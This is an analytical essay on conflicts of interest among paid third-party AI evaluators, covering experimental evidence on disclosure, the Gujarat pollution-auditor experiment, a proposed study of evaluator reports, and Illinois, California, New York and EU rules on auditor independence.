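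One reason disclosure can fail to reduce bias is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has seen. Cain's dissertation describes a test in which 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a number 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the person who supplied the number wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read a vague notice that the person "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another. None of the warnings had a significant effect on their answers, so precise wording alone may not be enough to correct a misleading headline figure.

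Experts did no better in the most realistic study, a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* reported in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019). Over nearly four years, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts. The first reviewer of each manuscript had an even chance of receiving the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations, and later reviewers alternated between receiving them and not, so that reviews of the same manuscript could be compared with and without disclosure. Reviewers did not know who the authors were, which kept an author's reputation from affecting the scores.

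Reviewers who saw the declarations rated manuscripts 2.74 out of 5 on average, and those who did not rated them 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85 respectively, so reviewers who knew about the conflict gave, if anything, slightly higher ratings. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.05 to 0.26, so the data are hard to reconcile with a penalty larger than 0.05 points.

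The reviewers thought conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them. When asked afterwards what score they would have given in the other group, they gave almost the same number (2.67, against an actual 2.69). UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), an announcement from one of the universities involved, suggests that reviewers had no clear guidance on how to weigh a conflict. Løberg, a commentator quoted in the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet (2020), suspects that reviewers judge quality by whether the researchers did something right or wrong, and that knowing about a conflict may instead affect how credible they find the work.

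The second explanation has some support. John and colleagues note that in most earlier studies, which used short fictional abstracts, doctors found research less credible when it disclosed a conflict. But disclosure had no effect in the one study that showed each doctor a single abstract, which made the study's purpose less obvious. People reading an AI evaluation are also likely to see one report at a time.

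Readers do better when they can compare. In an experiment by Cain and his co-authors, people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, but gave it less weight beside advice from someone without a conflict. Christopher Robertson, a law professor at the University of Arizona, likewise found that mandatory disclosure improved laypeople's performance when unbiased advisers were also available. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that comparison seemed to work only under four conditions:

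- Readers knew that the unbiased advice was unbiased.
- They knew that the other adviser had a conflict.
- The conflicted advice was clearly biased.
- Both pieces of advice arrived at the same time.

A developer could meet at least two of these conditions by putting a paid evaluator's findings in its system card beside those of a government institute that tested the same model, with the source of funding next to each. An evaluator's own report is usually published without another evaluator's findings for comparison.

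Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In a game described by Loewenstein and colleagues, advisers could recommend a worse die roll that benefited themselves. Of the players given this bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser did not disclose the interest and 81% when the adviser did, although disclosure made players trust the advice less. Refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when players decided in private or had time to think, so it should hardly affect someone reading a report at home. It could affect a regulator or board member who hears the findings from the evaluator in person, and who would do better to decide after the meeting.

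### Whether disclosure discourages conflicts

Unlike the advisers in these experiments, those in Sah and Loewenstein's second experiment could choose whether to have a conflict. The 101 advisers chose between a payment scheme that rewarded them for misleading their partner and one that rewarded accuracy. The share who accepted the conflict was 63% when they knew that their partner would not find out and 33% when they had to disclose it.

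Advice improved as a result. Suggestions averaged 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who turned down the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it, and most gave an ethical reason for their choice.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, repeated the result and added a group that could choose whether to disclose. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% under mandatory disclosure and about 23% under voluntary disclosure. However, disclosure did not improve the advice of those who kept their conflicts. They suggested a number about 144 too high when the conflict was secret and 146 too high when they had to disclose it.

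In the voluntary group, all the advisers who had rejected the conflict disclosed that they had none. In theory, this should push others to disclose. If evaluators without conflicts say so, readers will suspect the ones that stay silent. Those with small conflicts will then disclose to avoid being mistaken for those with large ones, until only those with the largest conflicts have a reason to stay silent. In the experiment, 55% of the advisers with a conflict also disclosed it.

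But the experimenters told each partner when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Nobody does this for readers of AI evaluations, who may not notice a missing sentence about payment. Similarly, Sah and Loewenstein mention that films released without a preview for critics earn more than films that critics panned, because some moviegoers infer nothing from the lack of reviews. Voluntary standards for evaluators will therefore work better if reports use a fixed form, where an empty box is easy to see.

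Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises research on US laws that require drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts introduced such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including generic versions. The federal law barely changed average payments and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. In states that published the payments, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

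Sah and Loewenstein argued that disclosure deters doctors more strongly from accepting larger gifts, because an expensive holiday damages a doctor's reputation more than a free pen. The payment data suggest that this is not always true. A doctor can easily give up a free lunch to keep her name off a public list, but once she is listed for a large consulting contract, she may have little left to protect by refusing payments.

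Evaluators could well respond in the same way. Disclosure gives staff a reason to sell shares or turn down speaking fees, and gives managers a reason to avoid side business that brings in little money. It also gives evaluators such as METR, which take no fees from developers, an advantage they can advertise. But it will probably not persuade a firm to give up a client that supplies 45% of its income.

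The research on disclosure also comes from a small group of researchers. George Loewenstein is an author of the 2005 and 2011 papers, *Nothing to Declare* and the peer review trial. He has reported both that disclosure can backfire and that it can help. Deck and Tracy's results and Robertson's give some independent support, but four papers that share an author are weaker evidence than four from separate groups.

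### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

If disclosure leaves large conflicts in place, the alternative is to change the conditions that create them. The best-known test of this took place in Gujarat, India, where the regulator requires certain factories to have outside auditors measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers choose their evaluators.

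*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with the regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the existing system, in which auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did.

For the other plants, the researchers made four changes:

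- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

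The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package, but not which of them were responsible, because every plant under the new rules got all four. The results could have looked the same if the repeat measurements alone had made auditors honest. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, so comparing the two years gives some indication of its effect, but by then auditors also had a year's experience of the new system.

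Separating the four would have required plants with every possible combination of them:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groups

473 ÷ 16 ≈ 30 plants per group

With groups that small, the researchers could have missed all but large effects. Bundling the changes was a reasonable way to test whether reform could work at all, but it limits what reformers elsewhere can copy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay evaluators. The Gujarat result supports such a fund only in combination with the other measures. A fund that paid evaluators but never checked their work might achieve much less.

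Repeat checks are probably the easiest of the four to try without new institutions. Suppose an evaluator shaded five results in a developer's favour and a second team reran a random fifth of all the tests. The chance that the second team would rerun at least one of the five is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A second team rerunning a test would need the same model version and settings, which the developer would have to preserve. Rerunning the test also cannot show that the evaluator left out a more informative one.

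### How far the results apply to AI tests

None of these studies examined AI evaluators, whose work differs from giving advice about coin jars. Many AI tests produce a score that a computer can calculate, and evaluators sign their reports and bear the consequences. The conflicted advisers also earned money directly when estimators guessed too high. An evaluator whose readers overestimate a model's safety may gain a future contract or better access, but that reward is less certain and comes later.

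An evaluator also has less room to distort a score after fixing the test and the scoring rule, so the coin-jar and house-price results probably overstate the danger for a simple pass rate. They apply better to the three parts of an evaluation that still require judgement.

Two honest evaluators can reach different conclusions because they chose different tests. One might test a model's knowledge of viruses, while the other tests whether a determined user could get round its safeguards. Evidence from drug trials is relevant because sponsored studies looked sound by the usual checks of method but still reported more favourable results. An evaluator that wants another contract can favour its client without falsifying anything, by leaving out the test most likely to embarrass the client.

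**The effort spent drawing out a model's abilities** can change even a score that a computer calculates. Suppose the invented firm tests whether developer B's model can complete a dangerous task, and the model succeeds in 10% of attempts. If the firm makes one attempt per task, the model will complete about 10% of such tasks. If it makes ten and counts any success, the figure will be much higher:

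1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Both numbers are accurate, and which one to use depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying. A drug company usually has to show an effect to get a good result, while a developer benefits when a search for dangerous abilities finds nothing. An evaluator can therefore help its client by stopping early. A short deadline would have the same effect without any bias, so the number of attempts should appear beside the score.

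**Wording** leaves the most room for bias. In the hypothetical test of B's model with 40 dangerous requests, the firm could describe the same result by writing that the model "refused the large majority of harmful requests" or that it "gave dangerous help about once in every seven attempts". The sweetener reviews suggest that a conflict can do the most damage here, since authors with industry ties reached favourable conclusions far more often than their results were favourable.

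The peer review trial's findings probably apply to journalists, officials and other researchers who read evaluations closely, which suggests that these readers will believe they have allowed for a conflict when they have not. The findings apply less to the general public, who may know too little about AI testing to try to correct for a conflict. *Nothing to Declare* applies best to shareholdings, gifts and side contracts, which evaluators can refuse. The Gujarat experiment applies best to scores that a second team can reproduce, and least to written judgements on whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

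Direct evidence would come from comparing paid reports with unpaid ones, or outside evaluators' findings with a developer's own, for the same model. These comparisons are hard to make from published documents. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

Simple comparisons can also mislead. METR studies different risks from SecureBio, so a difference in tone between their reports might reflect the subject rather than the funding. Outside evaluators may agree with a developer because the developer was right, or because it hired them to repeat its own tests. Single cases, such as SecureBio's critical report on GPT-5.5, cannot show how often evaluators with a conflict publish unwelcome findings.

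### A test of AI evaluators' reports

Researchers could start by asking reviewers to rate published reports without knowing who funded them. An assistant would remove the names of the evaluator and the developer, the disclosure, and anything else that revealed the funding. Each reviewer would read only the methods and results and record how safe the model seemed, then read the evaluator's conclusions and mark them as favourable or not, using a definition fixed in advance. Comparing the two ratings would show whether evaluators' conclusions were more favourable than their results.

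At least two reviewers should rate each report, and the researchers should publish how often the reviewers agreed. The researchers should also ask the reviewers to guess who had paid. If the guesses were much better than chance, the reviewers might have recognised the evaluator's style, and their ratings could reflect what they already thought of the evaluator.

The number of reports the researchers need depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. Suppose 60% of paid reports and 40% of unpaid ones reach favourable conclusions. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is:

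n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of reports in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, and p̄ is their average. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a real one. With 60% and 40%:

n = [1.96 × √0.50 + 0.84 × √0.48]² ÷ 0.20² ≈ 97

The test would need about 97 paid and 97 unpaid reports, or 194 in total. Other assumptions change this a great deal.

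| Favourable conclusions, paid | Favourable conclusions, unpaid | Reports needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 24 |
| 60% | 40% | 97 |
| 67% | 50% | 131 |

The last row uses the ratio from the Cochrane review, so if payment affects AI evaluations about as much as it seems to affect drug studies, 97 reports per group would be too few.

Reports from the same evaluator also tend to resemble one another, so ten reports by one group tell researchers less than ten by separate groups. If each evaluator contributed ten reports with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement would nearly double:

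97 × (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 184 per group

There are probably too few published reports for this. The eight evaluators and four developers compared earlier had 19 known relationships, so 194 reports would mean about ten per relationship. Unpaid reports would be scarcer. METR, which has four of those relationships, would have had to publish about two reports a month since 2022 to supply 97 by itself. The British and American government institutes could add some, but they test fewer models than a large sample would require, and a government's interests differ from those of a non-profit.

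Researchers would also struggle to sort the reports into paid and unpaid, because some, like Irregular's article on GPT-6 Astra, omit whether the developer paid. Misclassifying reports would make any difference between the two groups harder to detect. Evaluators could solve this now by stating in every report whether the developer paid, even if they kept the amount confidential. A pilot with 24 reports per group would then be worth running, though it could detect only a very large effect.

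Whether disclosure helps readers is easier to test, because it takes many readers but only one report. Researchers could use the invented firm's test of B's model, in which removing ten requests made the rate of dangerous answers look like 3% when it was really 15%. One group of readers would see only the 3% figure, a second would also see the weak disclosure, and a third would see the figure with the adequate disclosure and an added sentence on the ten missing requests. Each reader would then estimate how often the full model gives dangerous help. About 65 readers per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Because the researchers know the true rate, they could measure whether each disclosure moved readers' estimates closer to 15%.

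## Who checks the evaluators: laws, standards and other ways to pay

Evaluators write their own disclosure rules, and no regulator yet checks whether they follow them. Three US states and the European Union have adopted rules on outside checks of advanced AI, and the state rules take effect between 2027 and 2029. Most of these rules cover an evaluator's ties to the developer it examines but barely address its work for that developer's competitors.

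### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The Act defines a large frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Neither California nor New York requires such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

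A developer may not hire an auditor if either of them has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the results. The audit report must name the people who worked on it, describe any conflicts of interest they have, and describe the auditor's procedures for managing such conflicts. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

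The ban on financial interests would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, which invested $1 million in Goodfire, because the ban applies however small the stake. It would also stop Scale AI from auditing Meta, which owns 49% of Scale. But it would not stop Scale from auditing OpenAI, even though Meta competes with OpenAI. The report might not reveal this conflict either, because the duty to list actual conflicts covers only the audit's personnel, and Meta's stake is a conflict of the whole firm.

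Other cases are less clear because the Act does not define "financial interest". Accenture's Faculty unit could audit Anthropic while another part of the group promotes Anthropic's tools if the term means only shares and loans, but not if it also covers business partnerships. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio is similarly unclear. The Act defines "affiliate", but the ban refers only to the developer and the third party.

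The Act's audit also does not cover most of the work described so far. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has followed its published safety framework and made the required disclosures, and will assess its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model. The developer must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in model tests, but the Act sets no standard for those evaluators' independence. The invented firm could therefore test developer B's model in 2028 under the same contract as before.

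The Act does not mention work for competitors, so one firm could audit every large developer in the same year. It does protect developers against leaks by letting them restrict note-taking and copying, require auditors to read documents on the premises and bind auditors to confidentiality. These measures may keep one developer's secrets from another, but they do not prevent an auditor from going easy on the larger client.

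The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most:

1 ÷ 500 = 0.2% of annual revenue

Only developers face these penalties. The Act sets no fine for an auditor that hides a conflict, though the auditor would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit from its client.

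### California: a registry and a voluntary designation

California approached the problem from the other side and regulated the auditors. Two laws took this route on 9 September 2026.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the first, which requires a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon would probably fall outside that definition, unless a state law came to depend on it.

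Registered auditors must meet four conditions that bear directly on conflicts of interest:

- They may not audit a company if they have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee does not count as such an interest by itself.
- They may not evaluate a system or control that they materially designed, built or operated for the company.
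- People working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company during it.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The wording on interests is much broader than Illinois's. It could cover Accenture's partnership with Anthropic. It could also stop Scale AI from auditing a competitor of Meta, since a reasonable person might expect an owner's rivalry to affect the work. The self-review condition would affect Goodfire if it helped debug OpenAI's training and later audited the controls it had helped build.

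The rule on jobs is weaker than in an earlier version of the bill, which would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the enacted text, a tester can open salary talks with the developer within days of signing her report, so the rule does little to reduce her incentive to impress a future employer.

The registry will show each auditor's name, certifications, standard procedures and a description of its services in up to 500 words, but not its clients or fees. An audit report must describe gaps in the evidence and in the auditor's access, but the auditor owes that report to the company, not the public. The agency can adopt further standards on independence, and it could use that power to make auditors disclose which competing developers they serve. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after notice and a chance to fix the problem,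 and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these conditions by following their own profession's code.

The second law, SB 813 (CalMatters, 2026), creates a voluntary designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. Designated organisations may charge market rates but may not accept pay that depends on results, and they must report every year on changes to their funding that bear on their independence. They might have to report a large new contract with a competitor, although they could redact trade secrets.

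An earlier definition of independence required an organisation to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. Legislators dropped the financial criterion from the enacted version and kept the other two. Few commercial evaluators could have met the older wording, since almost any fee creates some dependence. But under the enacted criteria, the invented firm, which gets 45% of its income from developer A, could call itself independent of A if the agency sets no cap on that share.

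Earlier drafts would also have given developers some protection in court if a designated body had certified their model. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers less reason to seek certification, and therefore less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

### New York, Europe and the White House accord

New York nearly required audits before Illinois did. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but the final law dropped the requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved in each new model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing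 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this rule and a similar one in California self-described commitments rather than audit mandates. A developer could comply by reporting that it used no evaluators.

Enforcement starts in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, where the earlier text allowed $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Privately held developers must also file a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, or did so in the past five years, and Illinois has a matching rule. If the states publish these lists, evaluators checking for conflicts could more easily search for investors with stakes in rival developers.

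The EU approach rests on the AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter commits signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. A signatory is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Meta declined to sign the code. Breaches of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models can lead to fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the ceiling would be:

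20,000 × 3% = $600 million

That is 600 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

If the Commission decided that evaluators who work for a competitor are not independent, the small number of qualified evaluators would shrink further, and more developers could truthfully claim the exemption for those who search and find nobody. Requiring evaluators to disclose rival clients instead would avoid this.

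In Washington, developers have so far accepted only a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and has no legal force. Federal legislation could also affect state rules. Illinois will let developers comply with its Act by following a federal law instead, but only if that law also requires independent audits. Unless Congress overrode state law altogether, a bill such as the FRONTIER Act would therefore replace the Illinois audits only if it required equivalent ones.

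| Rule | Force and start | Penalty | Independence from the developer | Work for its competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Mandatory audits from 2028 | Up to $1m, then $3m, for the developer | No financial interest either way, no pay tied to results | Not mentioned |
| California AB 1405 | Mandatory registration for compliance auditors from 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral | No interest that would reasonably impair it | Not mentioned, though the general test could reach some cases |
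| California SB 813 | Voluntary, with criteria due by 2028 | Suspension or loss of designation | No operational or management dependence | Not mentioned |
| New York RAISE Act | Mandatory disclosure by developers from 2027 | Up to $1m, then $3m, for the developer | No rule | Not mentioned |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Fines under the AI Act | Independent external evaluators, with two exemptions | No specific rule |
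| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | None | External auditor | Not among the reported commitments |

Nobody prohibits an evaluator from serving competing developers or specifically requires it to disclose that it does. The lack of a prohibition seems right, given how few evaluators there are, but the lack of a disclosure requirement is harder to justify. Listing an auditor's other AI clients would add one line to a report that Illinois already requires.

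### What evaluators ask for

The evaluators' own proposals go further than the laws in some respects. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter includes a condition on other commercial business that would cover partnerships the Illinois ban might miss. The letter also calls for several embedded evaluators at each developer, while none of the state laws addresses the risk of relying on a single evaluator. Illinois, for example, requires only one auditor. But the letter binds no developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic each settled their own terms with evaluators in the two months after it appeared.

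In a paper for AVERI, Brundage's institute, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

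The assurance levels grade access and evidence. The paper treats independence as a separate principle, which calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors. An auditor with deep access could reach AAL-2 while earning half its income from the company, and a fully independent auditor could get no further than AAL-1 because the company showed it little. Readers could easily confuse assurance with independence, so an audit report should state both its assurance level and its financial ties.

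Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to inspect the audit firms of listed companies. This non-profit would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. That would address the lack of any penalty for the auditor in Illinois.

Finding people to run such a body would be difficult because, in a field of a few dozen organisations, most qualified inspectors have worked for an evaluator or a developer. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, though not necessarily on behalf of their employers. An inspector from METR would be judging organisations that compete with METR for access, so the body would need its own rules on recusal.

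### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

Accreditation would still leave a developer free to choose and pay its own judge. Five other arrangements change one or both of these.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers, through a levy | Managers may favour the largest contributors, and evaluators may flatter the managers |
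| Assignment by a third party | A neutral body, perhaps by lot | The developer or a fund | Evaluators move between rivals more often |
| Fee set by a regulator | The developer | The developer, at a fixed price | Evaluators that cannot compete on price may compete on leniency |
| Philanthropy | Donors decide whom to support, and the developer decides whom to admit | Donors | Donors may hold shares in developers or favour certain findings |
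| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government may also be a customer or promoter of the developer |

A **pooled fund** breaks the direct link between a report and the next payment. If a fund replaced all of the hypothetical firm's developer fees, the firm would get 70% of its income from one payer, whereas its largest client used to supply 45%. That is an improvement only if the fund's managers do not care whether a report is favourable. If developer A supplied 40% of the levy that finances the fund, it would still be the indirect source of 28% of the firm's income (40% of 70%), but it could no longer withdraw that money from one evaluator after a bad report. The levy has to be compulsory, because a developer that can leave the fund can threaten to do so.

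**Assignment** stops developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, and it was part of the package that made pollution auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment. For evaluators of AI it has a cost that hardly matters for factory smoke. Suppose a neutral body matched five evaluators with five developers by lot every year. The chance that an evaluator would move to a different developer the following year is:

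1 − 1/5 = 80%

Most evaluators would then arrive at a competitor with fresh knowledge of the last client's models, which cooling-off periods are meant to prevent. Assigning an evaluator to the same developer for three years would mean fewer moves but give the two more time to become familiar. Drawing lots only among evaluators whose staff have completed their cooling-off periods is probably a better compromise, even if that sometimes leaves only two to choose from.

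**A fee set by a regulator** is the weakest of the five when used alone. It prevents a developer from overpaying a friendly evaluator or underpaying a thorough one. But the developer still chooses the evaluator, and when every evaluator charges the same, they win contracts mainly through a reputation for being easy to work with. A fixed fee works better with assignment.

METR, an evaluator funded by philanthropy, takes no fees, but donors can have financial stakes in developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An evaluator that accepts money from a donor who owns part of a developer should disclose that tie. Donors can also stop giving, and an evaluator whose grant ends may then seek fees from developers.

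Government institutes depend least on developers for income, but they have other ties. In July 2025 the British government signed a memorandum with OpenAI on using its technology in public services and on investment in the country, while the government's AI Security Institute was testing OpenAI's models. The agreement may not affect the institute's work at all, but an outsider would ask whether it does, as they would of a consultancy in the same position. A change of government can also alter what an institute tests or whether it publishes.

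None of the five arrangements determines who grants access. If a fund pays SecureBio and a lottery selects it, the developer can still limit it to four days with a model. Only a legal duty changes that, and Illinois has one for its auditors. They must receive all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Extending that duty to model tests would probably do more for evaluators' independence than any change in who pays, because even an evaluator that takes no fees needs access.

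### Working for the regulator and the developers

When governments rely on outside expertise, they become clients of the evaluators too. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that advises the European Commission, and METR has a contract with the Commission's AI Office. The Commission enforces the AI Act against companies whose models both groups test.

Few people know how to measure whether a model helps with biological weapons, so a regulator that excluded everyone who had worked with developers would get worse advice. But an evaluator that advises a regulator while serving developers faces conflicts that it would not face by serving two rival developers. The evaluator might learn which companies the regulator plans to investigate, and a developer client would pay a great deal for that information. The evaluator might also pass a developer's confidential results to the regulator, or hold back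 advice that would hurt a client. It might even help to decide what counts as an adequate test. SecureBio licenses its own tests to several developers, so a standard that favoured those tests would bring it business. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has steered its advice in this way.

McKinsey's opioid work is a warning about conflicts of interest. For years the firm advised Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, and other opioid companies while it also worked for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates their products. In April 2022 the House Committee on Oversight and Reform reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers, some at the same time, and that the firm had used its FDA connections to win business from companies. McKinsey said its FDA projects concerned administration and operations, not particular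 drugs. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $650 million to settle Justice Department investigations of its work for Purdue, including an allegation that it had failed to disclose the conflict to the FDA. McKinsey's bankruptcy disclosures led to a separate settlement.

The comparison is not exact, because McKinsey was helping Purdue to sell more of its drug, whereas SecureBio looks for dangers in developers' models, which the Commission also wants to know about. But any evaluator that gives a regulator general advice could use McKinsey's defence, and that defence does not address the concern. A consultant who advises on how an agency organises its work learns how the agency thinks, even if nobody mentions a particular product.

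Evaluators that work for both a regulator and AI developers could avoid most of these problems with a few fixed rules. Before signing a contract with either, they could tell the regulator about every developer client and tell each developer about their contract with the regulator. They could assign different staff to the two kinds of work and stay out of enforcement cases that involve a client. The regulator could publish the list of clients, since the public relies on the regulator's decisions. It should also ask a second adviser that doesn't sell tests to review any recommendation on which tests the law should require.

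### Whether voluntary evaluation can be independent

Sceptics think all this effort addresses the wrong problem. They believe an evaluator is independent only if it can demand access and publish what it finds. A developer that volunteers for a test can choose the tester, narrow the scope, redact the report or end the arrangement. Brundage and colleagues favour outside audits but accept much of this argument, writing that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The sceptics add that voluntary tests can do harm, because a developer can cite a respected evaluator and legislators may conclude that the industry is already supervised.

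Compulsory evaluation would solve only part of this problem. During the drafting of the EU code, the think tank interface argued in its *Position Statement* for mandatory outside assessment, citing the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that profit and internal conflicts make companies poor judges of themselves. But Enron and Wirecard both had external auditors, as the law required. Arthur Andersen, which Enron paid $52 million in 2000, and EY, which audited Wirecard for about a decade, approved accounts that turned out to be false. In Illinois, too, developers will choose and pay the auditors that the law requires.

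Defenders of voluntary work reply that imperfect access is better than none. Without it, the public would not know about the weaknesses SecureBio reported in GPT-5.5's safeguards or the flaws METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring, and the evaluators would not have learned what to ask for next time. Developers did not have to give them access, so a group that refused every imperfect offer would protect its reputation but would not learn what access could have shown it.

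The two sides disagree partly about how voluntary arrangements affect legislation, and the evidence slightly favours the defenders. In the findings of the RAISE Act, New York's legislators observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and treated the uneven quality of those frameworks as a reason to make disclosure mandatory. After New York dropped audits, MultiState expected safety advocates to keep pressing for them, and Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026. But it is impossible to know whether New York's legislators would have insisted on audits if developers had had no outside testers to point to.

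The sceptics are right that a test should not be called "independent" if the developer controls its scope and publication. But that is a weaker argument for refusing the work, because an evaluator can accept a narrow engagement and still inform the public if it is free to publish the terms, including what it asked for and did not get. If the contract also forbids that, as the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot did for redactions, readers cannot tell a cautious finding from a censored one. An evaluator should turn down a contract whose limits it must keep secret, because the developer would get to use the evaluator's name while the public gained almost nothing.
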